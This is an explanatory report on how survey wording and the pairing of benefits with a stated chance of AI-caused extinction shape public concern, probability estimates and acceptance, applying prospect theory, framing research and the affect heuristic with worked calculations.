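# How Weighing Risks Against Benefits Changes Concern About AI Catastrophe

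## The question and the ideas needed to answer it

Some surveys about dangerous technologies ask people how worried they are about the danger. Others present the danger alongside the technology's possible benefits and ask whether people would accept the danger for the sake of those benefits. With artificial intelligence (AI), the most extreme danger is a catastrophe that kills everyone, and the hoped-for benefits include cures for most diseases. Psychologists and political scientists have studied for decades how the form of a question changes the answer, mostly for other risks, and their ideas can be applied to AI with some care.

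Suppose a pollster asks a woman, "How concerned are you that AI could threaten human survival?" and she says she is not very concerned. A week later another pollster asks her, "Would you accept a 5% chance that everyone dies for a 95% chance of curing most disease?" and she refuses at once. She may have answered two different questions, in which case her refusal doesn't reveal a worry that the first pollster missed. The first pollster left her to judge how likely a catastrophe is, and perhaps she thinks the chance is one in ten thousand. The second fixed it at 5%. Her neighbour could give the opposite answers and be just as consistent. He might be very worried about AI and put the danger at about 5%, but still accept the offer because disease is going to kill most of the people he loves.

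### Concern, estimate and acceptance

Their answers draw on three separate judgements. *Concern* is how worried someone is. An *estimate* is how likely they think the harm is. *Acceptance* is whether they would take the risk for the benefit.

How concerned people are about a risk can easily differ from how likely they think it is. Ferrer, Klein and colleagues (2018), in *When does risk perception predict protection motivation for health threats?*, give the example of a brain tumour: most people would agree that their own chance of one is extremely low, but some of them are still frightened of it. Their survey on 32 health conditions therefore used one seven-point item for how likely people thought they were to get each condition and another for how fearful they were of getting it. Meier and Song (2025), in *Question Order Effects in Multidimensional Risk Perception Measurement*, observe that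 many older measures of "risk perception" covered only deliberate judgements such as likelihood, while others covered only feelings such as concern, worry and fear. So two studies can both report how much risk people see in AI but have measured different things.

Whether people accept a risk also depends on what they get in return. In *Acceptable Risk* (1994), Fischhoff argued that nobody should consider a technology's risks, however small, apart from its benefits, or decide whether a risk is acceptable without considering the views of everyone exposed to it. The second condition matters a great deal for the offer to the woman above, because she would be accepting a risk of death for eight billion other people. She might refuse because she thinks the decision isn't hers to make, whatever she thinks of the odds.

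Some recent surveys on AI measure these judgements separately. *Rethinking AI Literacy Education in Higher Education* (2026) asked participants to rate their concern about twelve named AI risks from 1 to 5. They then read ten scenarios, including hiring platforms and healthcare diagnostics, and rated both the perceived risk of each system and their willingness to adopt it. *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* (2026) asked respondents to judge how severe and how plausible the risks in a scenario were and, separately, how acceptable they were. Respondents also explained in their own words how they had weighed risk against benefit. These measures don't match the three terms exactly, since a 1-to-5 rating of "perceived risk" isn't a probability and may well also reflect how bad the respondent thinks the harm would be. The scenarios also concern everyday uses of AI, which people can decline and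 go on much as before.

### The 19-to-1 gamble

This report uses the second pollster's offer as a running example and calls it the 19-to-1 gamble. Taking the gamble brings a 95% chance of a large benefit and a 5% chance that everyone dies, with no other possible outcome. The alternative is not taking the gamble.

The name comes from the way bookmakers express chances. *Odds against* an event set the chances of its not happening against the chances of its happening. Picture a drum with twenty tickets in it, nineteen for the benefit and one for the catastrophe. The odds against the catastrophe are 19 to 1. To turn that into a probability, count all the tickets, 19 + 1 = 20, and divide the bad ones by the total: 1/20, or 0.05, or 5%. What remains is 19/20, or 95%. In general,

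odds of *a* to *b* against = a probability of *b* / (*a* + *b*),

and, going back, a probability *p* corresponds to odds of (1 − *p*)/*p* to 1 against. For the gamble that is 0.95/0.05 = 19.

People sometimes misread odds of 19 to 1 against as a 1 in 19 chance. That makes little difference here, since 1 in 19 is about 5.3% and the correct chance, 1 in 20, is 5%. The error is much larger at short odds. Odds of 1 to 1 against mean a 1 in 2 chance, but the same misreading would give 1 in 1, which is a certainty.

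Confusing a 5% chance that everyone dies with the certain death of 5% of people is a worse mistake. With eight billion people alive, the average number of deaths is 400 million in both cases, but only the first could end humanity. Someone could reasonably dread one much more than the other, so a pollster who swaps them is asking about a different risk, not just changing the wording.

### Expected value and invariance

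The usual starting point for judging a gamble is its *expected value*: multiply the value of each outcome by its probability and add up the results. Kahneman and Tversky (1984), in *Choices, Values, and Frames*, use a choice between $800 for sure and an 85% chance of $1,000, with a 15% chance of nothing. The gamble's expected value is

0.85 × $1,000 + 0.15 × $0 = $850,

which is $50 more than the sure sum. Nobody who plays once walks away with $850, of course. The figure is roughly what a player would average over a great many rounds, and a gamble with human extinction in it allows no more rounds after a loss.

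Calculating the expected value of the 19-to-1 gamble in the same way requires measuring a cure for most disease and the death of everyone on one scale. Let not taking the gamble count as zero, *B* be the value of the benefit, and *D* be the size of the loss if everyone dies. The expected value is then 0.95*B* − 0.05*D*, which is above zero only if *B* is more than one-nineteenth of *D*. A person who counts only those now alive will put *D* much lower than someone who also counts all the generations that would never be born, and no calculation of this kind can show that either is wrong. Kahneman and Tversky grant that such an actuarial approach has some appeal where lives are at stake, but add that it can't be applied to outcomes that have no objective measure. Economists and decision theorists usually replace money with *utility*, the subjective worth of an outcome to the person choosing,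 and still weight it by probability. This accommodates the person who prefers the sure $800, as well as people on both sides of the 19-to-1 gamble.

So on this account, rationality allows either a yes or a no, but it requires the same answer however someone describes the gamble, a requirement called *invariance*. "19 to 1 against", "1 in 20" and "5%" all go into the sum as 0.05. In *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, Tversky and Kahneman list four main assumptions behind the standard theory of rational choice, order them by how compelling they are, and treat invariance as one that every theorist accepts. It is compelling because the drum holds the same twenty tickets whether the seller mentions the nineteen or the one. Someone who would draw after hearing about the nineteen but refuse after hearing about the one is responding to wording that doesn't affect which ticket comes out.

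Invariance also matters for political reasons. In *The Implications of Framing Effects for Citizen Competence*, Druckman (2001) asks what officials should do when most citizens prefer policy A to policy B under one wording and B to A under another. If a majority would take the 19-to-1 gamble in one version of a poll and refuse it in another, a government that wanted to follow public opinion on AI would have no clear majority preference to follow.

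### Restating facts and adding facts

A *frame* is one way of describing a set of options, and different frames for the same options may lead people to choose differently. *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981) compares frames to viewpoints on two mountains, whose relative height can appear to change as the viewer moves. Much of a frame's effect can depend on the *reference point*, the state of affairs from which a person counts outcomes as gains or losses. If a woman's reference point is the world as it is, a cure for most disease is a possible gain. If she already expects the cure, turning down the gamble that could bring it feels like a loss. Prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people choose under risk, is based on this difference between gains and losses.

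Researchers use "framing" for two different things, which causes much confusion. Druckman distinguishes equivalency frames from emphasis frames. An *equivalency* frame restates the same fact in other words, as when a politician promises 95% employment instead of 5% unemployment. An *emphasis* frame brings in another consideration. In one of his examples, a newspaper can present a Ku Klux Klan rally as a matter of free speech or of public safety. A reader who comes to oppose the rally after thinking about safety is not contradicting herself, because she has taken a further consideration into account and given it more weight. But a voter who likes an economic programme at 95% employment and dislikes it at 5% unemployment violates invariance, because both figures describe the same outcome. Only the voter's change of mind is a framing effect in the strict sense. Changes of numerical format are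 also equivalency frames. In *Equivalence and emphasis frames*, Brugman (2025) counts a switch from "per 100 people" to "per 10,000 people" as a restatement, and by the same logic so is a switch from 5% to 19 to 1 against.

Telling people that AI might cure most disease may raise a possibility they hadn't considered. That possibility bears directly on whether the risk is worth taking, so people may be updating sensibly if they change how acceptable they find the risk. It is much harder to justify a change in their estimate of how likely a catastrophe is. The prospect of cures is not in itself evidence that a catastrophe is less likely. If anything, it suggests the opposite, because a system able to deliver cures would have to be powerful. Concern falls somewhere in between, because some people may take "how concerned are you?" to mean "how do you feel about this, all things considered?"

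Whether a new wording restates a question or adds something to it isn't always obvious. Americans favour more government help for "poor people" but oppose it for "people on welfare", and some scholars have treated this as a mere wording effect. Druckman points out that many poor people are not on welfare, so the two questions may be about different groups. The wordings below look roughly equivalent, but most of them are not.

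| One wording | Another wording | What differs |
|---|---|---|
| A 5% chance that AI kills everyone | Odds of 19 to 1 against AI killing everyone | Number format only |
| A 5% chance that AI kills everyone | A 95% chance that it does not | Which outcome the speaker names |
| A 5% chance that AI kills everyone | AI is certain to kill 5% of people | The risk itself |
| How concerned are you about AI? | How concerned are you about AI, which could cure most disease? | The second adds a benefit |
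| How concerned are you about AI? | Would you take the 19-to-1 gamble? | The judgement, plus a stated chance and a benefit |

Sher and McKenzie, in *Framing Effects and Rationality*, argue that even two logically equivalent sentences can give a listener different information, because speakers don't choose between them at random. Suppose, with invented numbers, that speakers who favour the 19-to-1 gamble describe it by the 95% chance of survival seven times in ten, that speakers who oppose it do so four times in ten, and that a listener thinks either sort of speaker equally likely. When she hears the survival wording, the chance that the speaker favours the gamble rises from 50% to 0.35/(0.35 + 0.20), about 64%. When she hears the wording about death, it falls to 0.15/(0.15 + 0.30), about 33%. If she thinks the speaker knows something about AI, she would be foolish to ignore this evidence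 of the speaker's view. Sher and McKenzie conclude that invariance should hold only between descriptions from which a listener can draw the same relevant inferences. This seems logically right to me, but how far it excuses framing effects in practice depends on whether people treat a pollster's choice of words as a hint.

### What evidence would answer the question

The best evidence would come from an experiment on AI itself. Researchers would randomly assign people to read about the same catastrophe as a 5% chance or as odds of 19 to 1 against, with or without the promised benefit, and then record each person's concern and probability estimate separately. The groups told of the benefit would also say whether they accept the risk. A difference between the 5% and 19-to-1 groups would be a framing effect in the strict sense. A difference between the groups with and without the benefit would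 show whether learning of it changes concern and estimates or only acceptance.

*Equivalency Framing of Problems and Policy Solutions*, by Sahn, Stoker and Lerman, is a partial model from outside AI. They gave a representative sample of American adults either facts about a social problem, such as unsafe drinking water, or a policy to remedy it, and worded these in positive or negative terms. They measured worry about the problem separately from support for the policy.

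Researchers also need to randomise the order of the questions. When Meier and Song varied it among 1,352 people, answers to a general question about how risky a hazard is were closer to the answers to specific questions if the general question came last. Two ordinary polls with different samples, question orders and wordings can't isolate the effect of any one of these. Experiments on surgery or unemployment can't settle the matter for AI either, because, as Druckman stresses, the effects of restating a fact vary a good deal with the context.

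## Sure outcomes against gambles: what prospect theory predicts

By expected value, the 19-to-1 gamble is worth taking if the benefit would be more than one-nineteenth as good as everyone's death would be bad. People often don't choose that way, even with small sums of money, and in 1979 Kahneman and Tversky published prospect theory to describe how they do choose. As in expected value, each outcome's value is multiplied by a weight and the results are added. But prospect theory replaces the objective size of a gain or loss with how large it feels, and the stated probability with a *decision weight*. The theory describes people's choices and isn't advice on how to choose.

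In *Advances in Prospect Theory*, Tversky and Kahneman (1992) revised the theory and estimated its parameters. They recruited 25 graduate students from Berkeley and Stanford for three one-hour sessions each. A computer showed the student a gamble, such as a 25% chance of $150 and a 75% chance of $50, along with seven sure sums, and the student chose between the gamble and each sum. A second list, with more closely spaced sums, then narrowed down the sum at which the student switched between the gamble and the sure money. That sum is the gamble's *cash equivalent*.

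### Gains and losses

In prospect theory, people count outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and the feeling grows more slowly than the amount. Going from $10 to $20 feels like more of an improvement than going from $110 to $120. Losses also weigh more than gains of the same size, which is loss aversion. For a gain or loss of size *x*, with ^ meaning "to the power of", the 1992 formulas are

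value of a gain = *x*^0.88

value of a loss = −2.25 × *x*^0.88.

The 0.88 and the 2.25 are medians across the students. On this scale, winning $100 has a value of 57.5 and losing $100 has a value of −129.5. Winning $200 has a value of 105.9, slightly less than twice the value of winning $100.

Loss aversion is clearest in 50-50 bets. The median student would risk losing $100 only for an equal chance of winning at least $202. For a possible loss of $25, the required win was $61.

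### Decision weights and the pull of certainty

Probabilities undergo a similar distortion. Raising the chance of a prize from 90% to 100%, or from nothing to 10%, affects people more than raising it from 30% to 40%. The formula for the weight of a probability *p* is

*w*(*p*) = *p*^*c* / (*p*^*c* + (1 − *p*)^*c*)^(1/*c*),

where *c* is 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses, again the students' medians. The effect is to overweight small probabilities and underweight moderate and large ones. A 5% chance of a loss gets a weight of 0.111, more than double its numerical value, while a 95% chance of a gain gets only 0.793.

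The 1979 formula transformed the probability of each outcome separately, so it could rank a gamble above one that was plainly better. The 1992 version is called *cumulative* because it transforms the probability of doing at least as well as a given gain. The weight of that gain is this transformed probability minus the transformed probability of doing better. The 19-to-1 gamble has only one gain and one loss, so nothing is subtracted and each weight is just the transformed probability of that outcome.

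The steepness of the scale near 100% produces the certainty effect, the extra weight people give to a sure outcome over a very likely one. In a question about an epidemic that Tversky and Kahneman asked in 1981, most people preferred an 80% chance of losing 100 lives to a certain loss of 75. But most also preferred a 10% chance of losing 75 lives to an 8% chance of losing 100. The second choice is the same as the first with both probabilities divided by ten, so under expected utility theory people should prefer the same option both times.

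*Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) found the same effect with money in a survey of 2,058 Americans. Some participants chose between $1 million for sure and a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. About 69% took the sure million. Others chose between an 11% chance of $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million, and 57% chose the latter. In both cases, trying for the $5 million lowers the chance of winning anything by one percentage point, but only in the first does it mean giving up a certain win.

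People can also favor an outcome because it seems certain when it isn't. Tversky and Kahneman described a game in which players have a 75% chance of winning nothing and a 25% chance of reaching a second stage, where they can have $30 for sure or an 80% chance of $45. Players had to choose before the first stage, and 74% chose the "sure" $30. Another group saw the same overall chances in one step, 25% for $30 or 20% for $45, and only 42% chose the $30. Talk about AI could easily have a similar effect. "If we keep control of it, AI will certainly cure most disease" sounds like a firm promise, even though it is uncertain whether we will keep control.

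### The fourfold pattern

Together, the value formula and the weights imply four attitudes to risk, depending on whether the outcome is a gain or a loss and whether it is likely or unlikely. By luck, the 1992 experiment included gambles at exactly the probabilities in the 19-to-1 gamble. These are the median cash equivalents:

| Gamble | Expected value | Cash equivalent | Attitude |
|---|---|---|---|
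| 95% chance of winning $100 | $95 | $78 | Cautious |
| 5% chance of winning $100 | $5 | $14 | Risk-seeking |
| 95% chance of losing $100 | −$95 | −$84 | Risk-seeking |
| 5% chance of losing $100 | −$5 | −$8 | Cautious |

The second row describes people who buy lottery tickets, and the fourth describes people who buy insurance. The 19-to-1 gamble combines the first and fourth rows, the two in which people are cautious. People give too little weight to its likely benefit and too much to its unlikely harm, and loss aversion adds further weight to the harm.

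Twenty-two of the 25 students showed the whole pattern, though not in every choice. The other three mostly preferred to gamble when there was a small chance of a loss, so even in this small group some people might have judged the 19-to-1 gamble quite differently from the median.

### The disease problem

In the best-known test of these ideas, Tversky and Kahneman asked students to imagine an unusual disease that was "expected to kill 600 people" and to choose between two programmes against it. One group read about lives saved and another about lives lost.

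| Version | Sure programme | Gamble | Chose the gamble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives saved (152 people) | "200 people will be saved" | 1/3 probability of saving 600, 2/3 of saving no one | 28% |
| Lives lost (155 people) | "400 people will die" | 1/3 probability that nobody will die, 2/3 that 600 will | 78% |

If 200 of the 600 people at risk survive, 400 die, so the two sure programmes are the same. The two gambles are also the same as each other. Yet most students chose the sure programme in the first version and the gamble in the second.

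The 1992 formulas reproduce this reversal. In the first version, the reference point is 600 deaths, so every survivor is a gain. Let saving 200 people have a value of 1. Saving 600 then has a value of 3^0.88 = 2.63, and a one-third chance of a gain has a weight of 0.336. The gamble's value is 0.336 × 2.63 = 0.88, which is less than 1, so the formulas favour the sure programme. In the second version, the reference point is no deaths, so every death is a loss. Let losing 400 people have a value of −1. Losing 600 then has a value of −(1.5^0.88) = −1.43, and a two-thirds chance of a loss has a weight of 0.564. The gamble's value is −0.81, a smaller loss than −1, so the formulas favour the gamble. Loss aversion plays no part in the reversal because neither version mixes gains with losses.

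The result has held up, though usually in a weaker form. Toubia and colleagues had participants answer on a six-point scale, from 1 for strongly favouring the sure programme to 6 for strongly favouring the gamble. The average was 2.85 among people who read about lives saved and 3.84 among those who read about lives lost. The scale's midpoint is 3.5, so the second group leaned only slightly towards the gamble. When the same people repeated the task a few weeks later, the averages were 2.83 and 3.76. In *Fear, Anger, and Risk Preference Reversals*, a study of 346 Chinese participants, 55% chose the sure programme when the outcomes were worded as gains and 27% when they were worded as losses. The wording had a large effect on choices but did not clearly reverse the majority, because the 55% was not reliably different from an even split.

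Researchers compare results like these using a measure called *d*, the gap between two groups' averages divided by the spread of individual answers. The percentages from 1981 convert to a *d* of about 1.2. The 2025 averages imply about 0.76, if the two groups were equal in size. Both are well above the typical result. Piñon and Gambara, in *A meta-analytic review of framming effect*, pooled studies published between 1997 and 2003 and found an average *d* of 0.437 for risky choices. If people would otherwise split evenly, an effect of that size would have roughly 41% choose the gamble under one wording and 59% under the other.

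Even this may be too high, because studies that find an effect are more likely to be published. McDonald (2021) pooled 146 experiments on positive and negative wording in moral judgements and found an average effect of 0.50 when different people saw each wording. Correcting for publication bias reduced it to 0.22, which would turn an even split into about 46% under one wording and 54% under the other. Moral judgements are a broader category than risky choices, but wording will probably move AI opinion less than it moved the students of 1981.

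### The weights applied to the 19-to-1 gamble

No participant in these experiments chose between a cure for most disease and a chance of extinction. We can still use the 1992 formulas to predict that choice if we assume they apply to such outcomes. The two weights are calculated as follows.

The weight of the 5% loss is calculated from 0.05^0.69 = 0.1266 and 0.95^0.69 = 0.9652. These add up to 1.0918, and 1.0918^(1/0.69) = 1.1357. The weight is therefore 0.1266 / 1.1357 = 0.111.

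The weight of the 95% gain is 0.95^0.61 / (0.95^0.61 + 0.05^0.61)^(1/0.61). Here 0.95^0.61 = 0.9692 and 0.05^0.61 = 0.1608, which add up to 1.1300, and 1.1300^(1/0.61) = 1.2219. The weight is therefore 0.9692 / 1.2219 = 0.793.

As before, let *B* be the size of the benefit and *D* the size of the loss if everyone dies, with the world as it is as the reference point. A person with the median numbers takes the gamble if

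0.793 × *B*^0.88 > 0.111 × 2.25 × *D*^0.88.

The multiplier on the right is 0.251 (from the unrounded weight), and dividing it by 0.793 gives 0.316. So (*B*/*D*)^0.88 has to be more than 0.316, and *B*/*D* has to be more than 0.316^(1/0.88), which is 0.27.

If everyone's death counts as a loss of 100, then, the benefit has to count as a gain of at least 27. Under expected value, a gain of 5.3 would be enough, which is 0.05/0.95 of the loss. The decision weights alone would raise the requirement from 5.3 to 14, and multiplying by 2.25 for loss aversion raises it to about 32. The exponent of 0.88 lowers it to 27, because it shrinks large amounts more than small ones and the loss is the larger amount.

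Prospect theory therefore predicts that someone who puts the benefit at 15 on this scale would refuse, even though the gamble has a positive expected value for them. Someone who puts the benefit at 3 would refuse because they think the gamble is a bad bet, and a poll would record the same answer for both.

### Three ways to set out the choice

The requirement of 27 depends on the choice being between a safe world and a gamble. People who argue about AI often describe the choice differently, which changes the theory's prediction.

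*A safe status quo against a gamble.* This is the 19-to-1 gamble as the second pollster put it, and it should produce the most refusals of the three structures. Refusing appeals to people because its outcome is certain, and any harm from accepting is a loss from what they already have. But someone who thinks pandemics or nuclear war could end civilisation anyway doesn't see the status quo as safe. For them, refusing is also a gamble, so it loses some of its appeal.

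*A sure benefit with an uncertain harm.* Suppose people take the cures for granted, perhaps because AI has already begun to deliver them, and the 5% chance of catastrophe comes later. If they value the benefit separately, its weight rises from 0.793 to 1. The condition becomes *B*^0.88 > 0.251 × *D*^0.88, so *B*/*D* has to be more than 0.251^(1/0.88) = 0.21. If they subtract the benefit from the harm instead, the catastrophe is a loss of *D* − *B*, and *B*/*D* has to be more than 0.27/1.27, which is also 0.21. Acceptance should rise somewhat, although the chance of everyone dying is the same.

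*A sure loss against a gamble.* Now take someone who already counts on living in a world without most disease. For them, refusing means losing the cure for certain. Accepting means a 95% chance of losing nothing and a 5% chance of losing the cure and everyone's life as well, a loss of *B* + *D*. There are only losses on both sides, so the 2.25 cancels out:

*B*^0.88 > 0.111 × (*B* + *D*)^0.88.

This requires *B*/(*B* + *D*) to exceed 0.111^(1/0.88) = 0.083, so *B*/*D* must exceed 0.083/0.917 = 0.09. Acceptance should be far higher than when people start from the world as it is.

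| Structure | Benefit needed under expected value | Benefit needed under prospect theory |
|---|---|---|
| Safe status quo against a gamble | 5.3 | 27 |
| Sure benefit, uncertain harm | 5.0 | 21 |
| Sure loss against a gamble | 5.3 | 9 |

*Everyone's death counts as a loss of 100. The figures apply the 1992 medians to the 19-to-1 gamble; no experiment has measured them.*

The first and third rows describe the same possible futures with the same chances, so the required benefit under expected value is 5.3 in both. Under prospect theory, the required benefit is two-thirds lower in the third row, only because the reference point is different.

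Even when they face a sure loss, as in the third row, people should ask for more than they would if they went by expected value, because they overweight a 5% chance. They pay more for insurance than the risk alone would justify in much the same way. In the disease problem people did gamble to avoid a sure loss, but the bad outcome there had a two-thirds chance, and people tend to underweight chances that large.

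What people take as their reference point is therefore crucial. Tversky and Kahneman say that it is usually a state people have got used to, but that social norms, expectations and aspirations can also set it. In their example, a gambler has lost $140 at the racetrack and is considering a $10 bet on a 15-to-1 long shot. A gambler who still compares their money with what they had before the first race sees a chance to break even, and will be keener to bet than one who has accepted the loss. Bets on long shots are in fact most popular in the last race of the day.

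Few people are used to a world without most disease, so most seem likelier to judge outcomes against the world as it is. A patient whose illness is getting worse may be an exception, since for them doing nothing already means a loss. The philosopher Nick Bostrom compares AI with risky surgery, which puts all of humanity in roughly that patient's position. Opponents of the gamble can reframe the choice too. Tversky and Kahneman report experiments in which more people accepted a sure loss to avoid a larger, uncertain one when the experimenter called the sure loss an insurance premium. Giving up some cures might similarly be easier to accept if it is described as insurance against catastrophe rather than as a plain loss.

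### How far the theory can be stretched

These predictions rest on choices by 25 students about sums of no more than $400. Tversky and Kahneman found that their weighting formula fitted well for probabilities between 5% and 95%, and the two probabilities in the 19-to-1 gamble are exactly those limits. They also expected people to be cautious about small chances of loss only "provided the outcomes are not extreme", a condition that extinction does not meet.

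Some evidence suggests that part of the pattern survives higher stakes. Tversky and Kahneman describe an experiment in Beijing by Kachelmeier and Shehata in which students could earn about three times their normal monthly income in one session. Even at the highest stakes, the students on average valued a 5% chance of a prize at three times its expected value. So trivial sums aren't the only reason people overweight small chances. But the experiment only tested chances of winning, and a few months' income is a far smaller stake than everyone's life.

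The value formula is harder to defend at this scale. Applied to deaths, an exponent of 0.88 makes the loss of eight billion people only about 520 million times as bad as the loss of one. Some people probably do respond this way, with each further death adding less to how bad the loss feels. Others think the death of everyone is worse than eight billion separate deaths because it also ends the human future, so for them the curve should get steeper as deaths increase. The required benefit would then be higher than 27, perhaps much higher.

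The multiplier of 2.25 is also open to question. Toubia and colleagues estimated each person's loss aversion from offers that included an even chance of losing $8. The median was 0.89, which means giving losses slightly less weight than gains. If 0.89 replaces 2.25 in the calculation for the 19-to-1 gamble and everything else stays the same, the required benefit drops from 27 to 9. This substitution is rough, because Toubia and colleagues estimated the curvature of people's values differently, but it shows that how much reluctance the formula predicts depends heavily on whose loss aversion is used.

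Outside a survey, nobody tells people that the chance of catastrophe is 5%. The woman from the first poll puts it at one in ten thousand, which is well below the range in which the formula fits, and Tversky and Kahneman warn that people may either greatly overweight very small probabilities or ignore them. They also note that people prefer bets with known chances to bets with vague ones, and that the weights for uncertain events may differ from those for stated probabilities. Prospect theory is therefore a better guide to the second pollster's question than to ordinary worry about AI.

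The disease problem may not be as clean a test as it looks. The psychologist David Mandel has argued that people may read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200". Similarly, "400 people will die" could mean at least 400 deaths. The two sure programmes would then be different, and it would be sensible to like the first and dislike the second. Researchers who have added the word "exactly" disagree about whether the effect persists.

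*A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects* includes an experiment by Druckman that described the sure programme by both numbers, 200 saved and 400 dead. The framing effect disappeared. Mandel's reading can explain this, because the two numbers add up to 600 and so 200 can't mean "at least 200". Prospect theory can explain it too, because a description that mentions both the saved and the dead no longer pushes people towards one reference point. But Mandel's reading can't explain the two-stage game for $30. Nobody takes a sure win of $30 to mean "at least $30" in one version and exactly $30 in the other, yet people's choices changed. His objection therefore weakens the disease problem as evidence of irrationality more than it weakens prospect theory as a whole.

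Some reluctance has nothing to do with values or weights. Toubia and colleagues asked people about a vaccine that had a 5% chance of killing them but would protect them from a flu that kills 10% of the people it infects. About 45% refused it. The 1992 formula gives a 5% chance of death a weight of 0.111 and a 10% chance a weight of 0.170, so the vaccine is clearly the better choice for anyone sure to catch the flu. Some who refused may have expected to escape infection, but the usual explanation is omission bias, a greater aversion to harm caused by acting than to harm caused by doing nothing. Taking the 19-to-1 gamble also means acting, and some people might turn it down for that reason even if they thought the world was in greater danger without it.

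## Judging risk and benefit together or apart

Prospect theory treats the value of a benefit and the chance of a catastrophe as separate inputs, so a person can value the cures more without thinking the catastrophe any less likely. In practice, people who hear good things about a technology tend to think it less dangerous, even if nobody has mentioned its dangers. How much weight people give each feature also depends on whether they look at one option by itself or compare it with another. Both effects can change people's answers when a question pairs a benefit with a 5% chance that everyone dies, though not always in the same direction.

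### One feeling behind two judgements

When people rate hazards, they usually rate the riskier ones as less beneficial. They tend to see smoking, alcohol and food additives as very risky and not very beneficial, and vaccines, antibiotics and X-rays as very beneficial and not very risky. But an activity's risk and benefit can be unrelated. The fun of roller-blading, for example, has nothing to do with the chance of colliding with a car. Across technologies, risk and benefit should if anything rise together, because societies accept a high risk only where the benefit is high and tend to ban the rest.

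In 1994 Alhakami and Slovic found that this inverse relation was linked to how much a person liked the activity. People who liked it tended to rate its risks low and its benefits high, and people who disliked it did the reverse. Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000), in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, proposed that people derive both judgments from one overall feeling about the thing, rather than working out each separately. This is called the affect heuristic. Slovic, Finucane and colleagues (2007), in *The affect heuristic*, define affect as a quality of goodness or badness that a person may feel without being conscious of it.

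The 1994 ratings could also have a less emotional explanation. People may think carefully but report a net figure, subtracting the benefit of X-rays, for example, before rating their risk. Finucane and colleagues reasoned that this subtraction takes time and a feeling doesn't, so the inverse relation should get stronger when people have to hurry.

They had 54 first-year psychology students in Western Australia rate the risks and benefits to Australian society of 23 activities and technologies, from bicycles to nuclear power plants. Twenty-eight of the students had about five seconds for each rating, while an on-screen clock ran down from green to red. The other 26 had no time limit.

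For each technology, the researchers calculated the correlation between the students' risk and benefit ratings. A correlation of −1 means that one rating falls by a constant amount for each point the other rises, and 0 means that they are unrelated. The correlations averaged −0.37 for the hurried students and −0.12 for the others. For alcoholic drinks, they were −0.71 with time pressure and 0.07 without it, and for nuclear power plants, −0.30 and −0.07. Correlations within each student's own ratings differed less, averaging −0.45 with time pressure and −0.33 without it, a difference of borderline statistical significance. The time pressure can't have been very strong, since, going by the total times, hurried students took about 4.4 seconds per risk rating and unhurried ones about 5.5.

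### Changing one judgement by informing people about the other

The second experiment is more important for AI because it changed what people knew. Just over 200 students at the University of Oregon rated the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives on ten-point scales. They then read a short text about each technology and rated it again. The researchers randomly assigned each student to texts describing high risks, low risks, high benefits or low benefits. They told students who read about risks that benefits would not be discussed, and vice versa.

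The high-benefit text on nuclear power, for instance, was about independence from imported oil and an almost unlimited supply of electricity, and didn't mention safety. Reading it should lower people's risk ratings if they judge risk and benefit from a single feeling, but leave those ratings unchanged if they judge the two separately.

Students who read that nuclear power had a good safety record lowered their risk rating from 7.48 to 6.61. They also raised their benefit rating, from 5.25 to 6.02, although they had learned nothing new about benefits. Ratings followed the same pattern for most other combinations of text and technology. The exceptions were the low-benefit texts on nuclear power and food preservatives, which didn't raise judged risk.

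Individual answers followed the pattern much less consistently than the averages did. Only half of the 657 attempts to change a student's mind succeeded, even on the attribute that the text was about. In the successful attempts, the other rating moved in the predicted direction in 45% of cases, stayed the same in 31% and moved in the opposite direction in 23%. So fewer than a quarter of all attempts changed both ratings as predicted. The affect heuristic describes a tendency in groups, and it would be a poor guide to what any one person will say after reading about AI and medicine.

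Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated this experiment with 1,552 people, half of them American and half British. They used the original texts and a statistical method that makes better use of each answer. These are the average changes in the rating that the text was not about:

| Text | Prediction | Average change on the ten-point scale |
|---|---|---|
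| High risk | Judged benefit falls | −1.01 |
| Low risk | Judged benefit rises | +0.74 |
| High benefit | Judged risk falls | −0.62 |
| Low benefit | Judged risk rises | −0.14 |

Three of the four predictions held up. The exception was that people who read that a technology had few benefits rated its benefits lower but didn't rate it as riskier. Efendic and colleagues suggest that bad news about benefits may not stir much feeling. Alternatively, people may realise that a technology with few benefits is unlikely to be very dangerous, since nobody would tolerate it otherwise.

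### Could the ratings simply be accurate?

A sceptic could say that cigarettes really are dangerous and of little use, and that solar power really is safe and useful, so anyone who rated both correctly would produce an inverse relation without consulting any feelings. When Finucane and colleagues compared the average risk and benefit ratings of different technologies, the correlation was −0.75 even among students who took their time, and dropping cigarettes and solar power weakened it only to −0.62. But when they compared different students' ratings of the same technology, the correlation among unhurried students averaged only −0.12. Differences between the technologies, real or imagined, probably account for much of the −0.75 correlation.

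A correlation between people's ratings of risk and benefit could also reflect differences in what they know. An engineer who has spent years working in nuclear power stations may have good reasons to think them both useful and safe, while her neighbour may have read only about Chernobyl.

Skagerlund, Forsblad and colleagues (2020), in *The Affect Heuristic and Risk Perception*, tested whether people create the pattern by matching one rating to the other. They asked 602 young Swedish adults about 64 activities, including skydiving, vaccination and reading a book. One group rated only risk, another rated only benefit, and a third rated both. The correlation of average ratings was −0.86 between the two separate groups and −0.85 in the group that rated both, so people don't need to see both questions to produce the pattern. This doesn't answer the sceptic, though, because two groups of accurate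 judges would also agree that taking ecstasy is risky and brings little benefit.

Randomly assigning the texts does answer the sceptic's objection. The same people rated the same technology before and after reading, so neither real differences between technologies nor long-standing differences between people can explain why they judged the risk to be lower after reading about benefits. The replication makes chance an unlikely explanation too.

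It is still unclear whether feelings cause the change. Neither experiment showed that a change in one rating alters the other through feelings, and Efendic and colleagues say that a more cognitive explanation remains possible. Students may have inferred safety from the high-benefit text, which said that nuclear power already supplied a substantial proportion of America's electricity. A reader could sensibly conclude that something so widely used must be fairly safe. People may also take "risky" to mean little more than "bad" and "beneficial" to mean "good", in which case both scales partly measure the same opinion. The cause may not matter much for predicting poll results, but it matters more for deciding whether people who become less worried after hearing about benefits have made a mistake.

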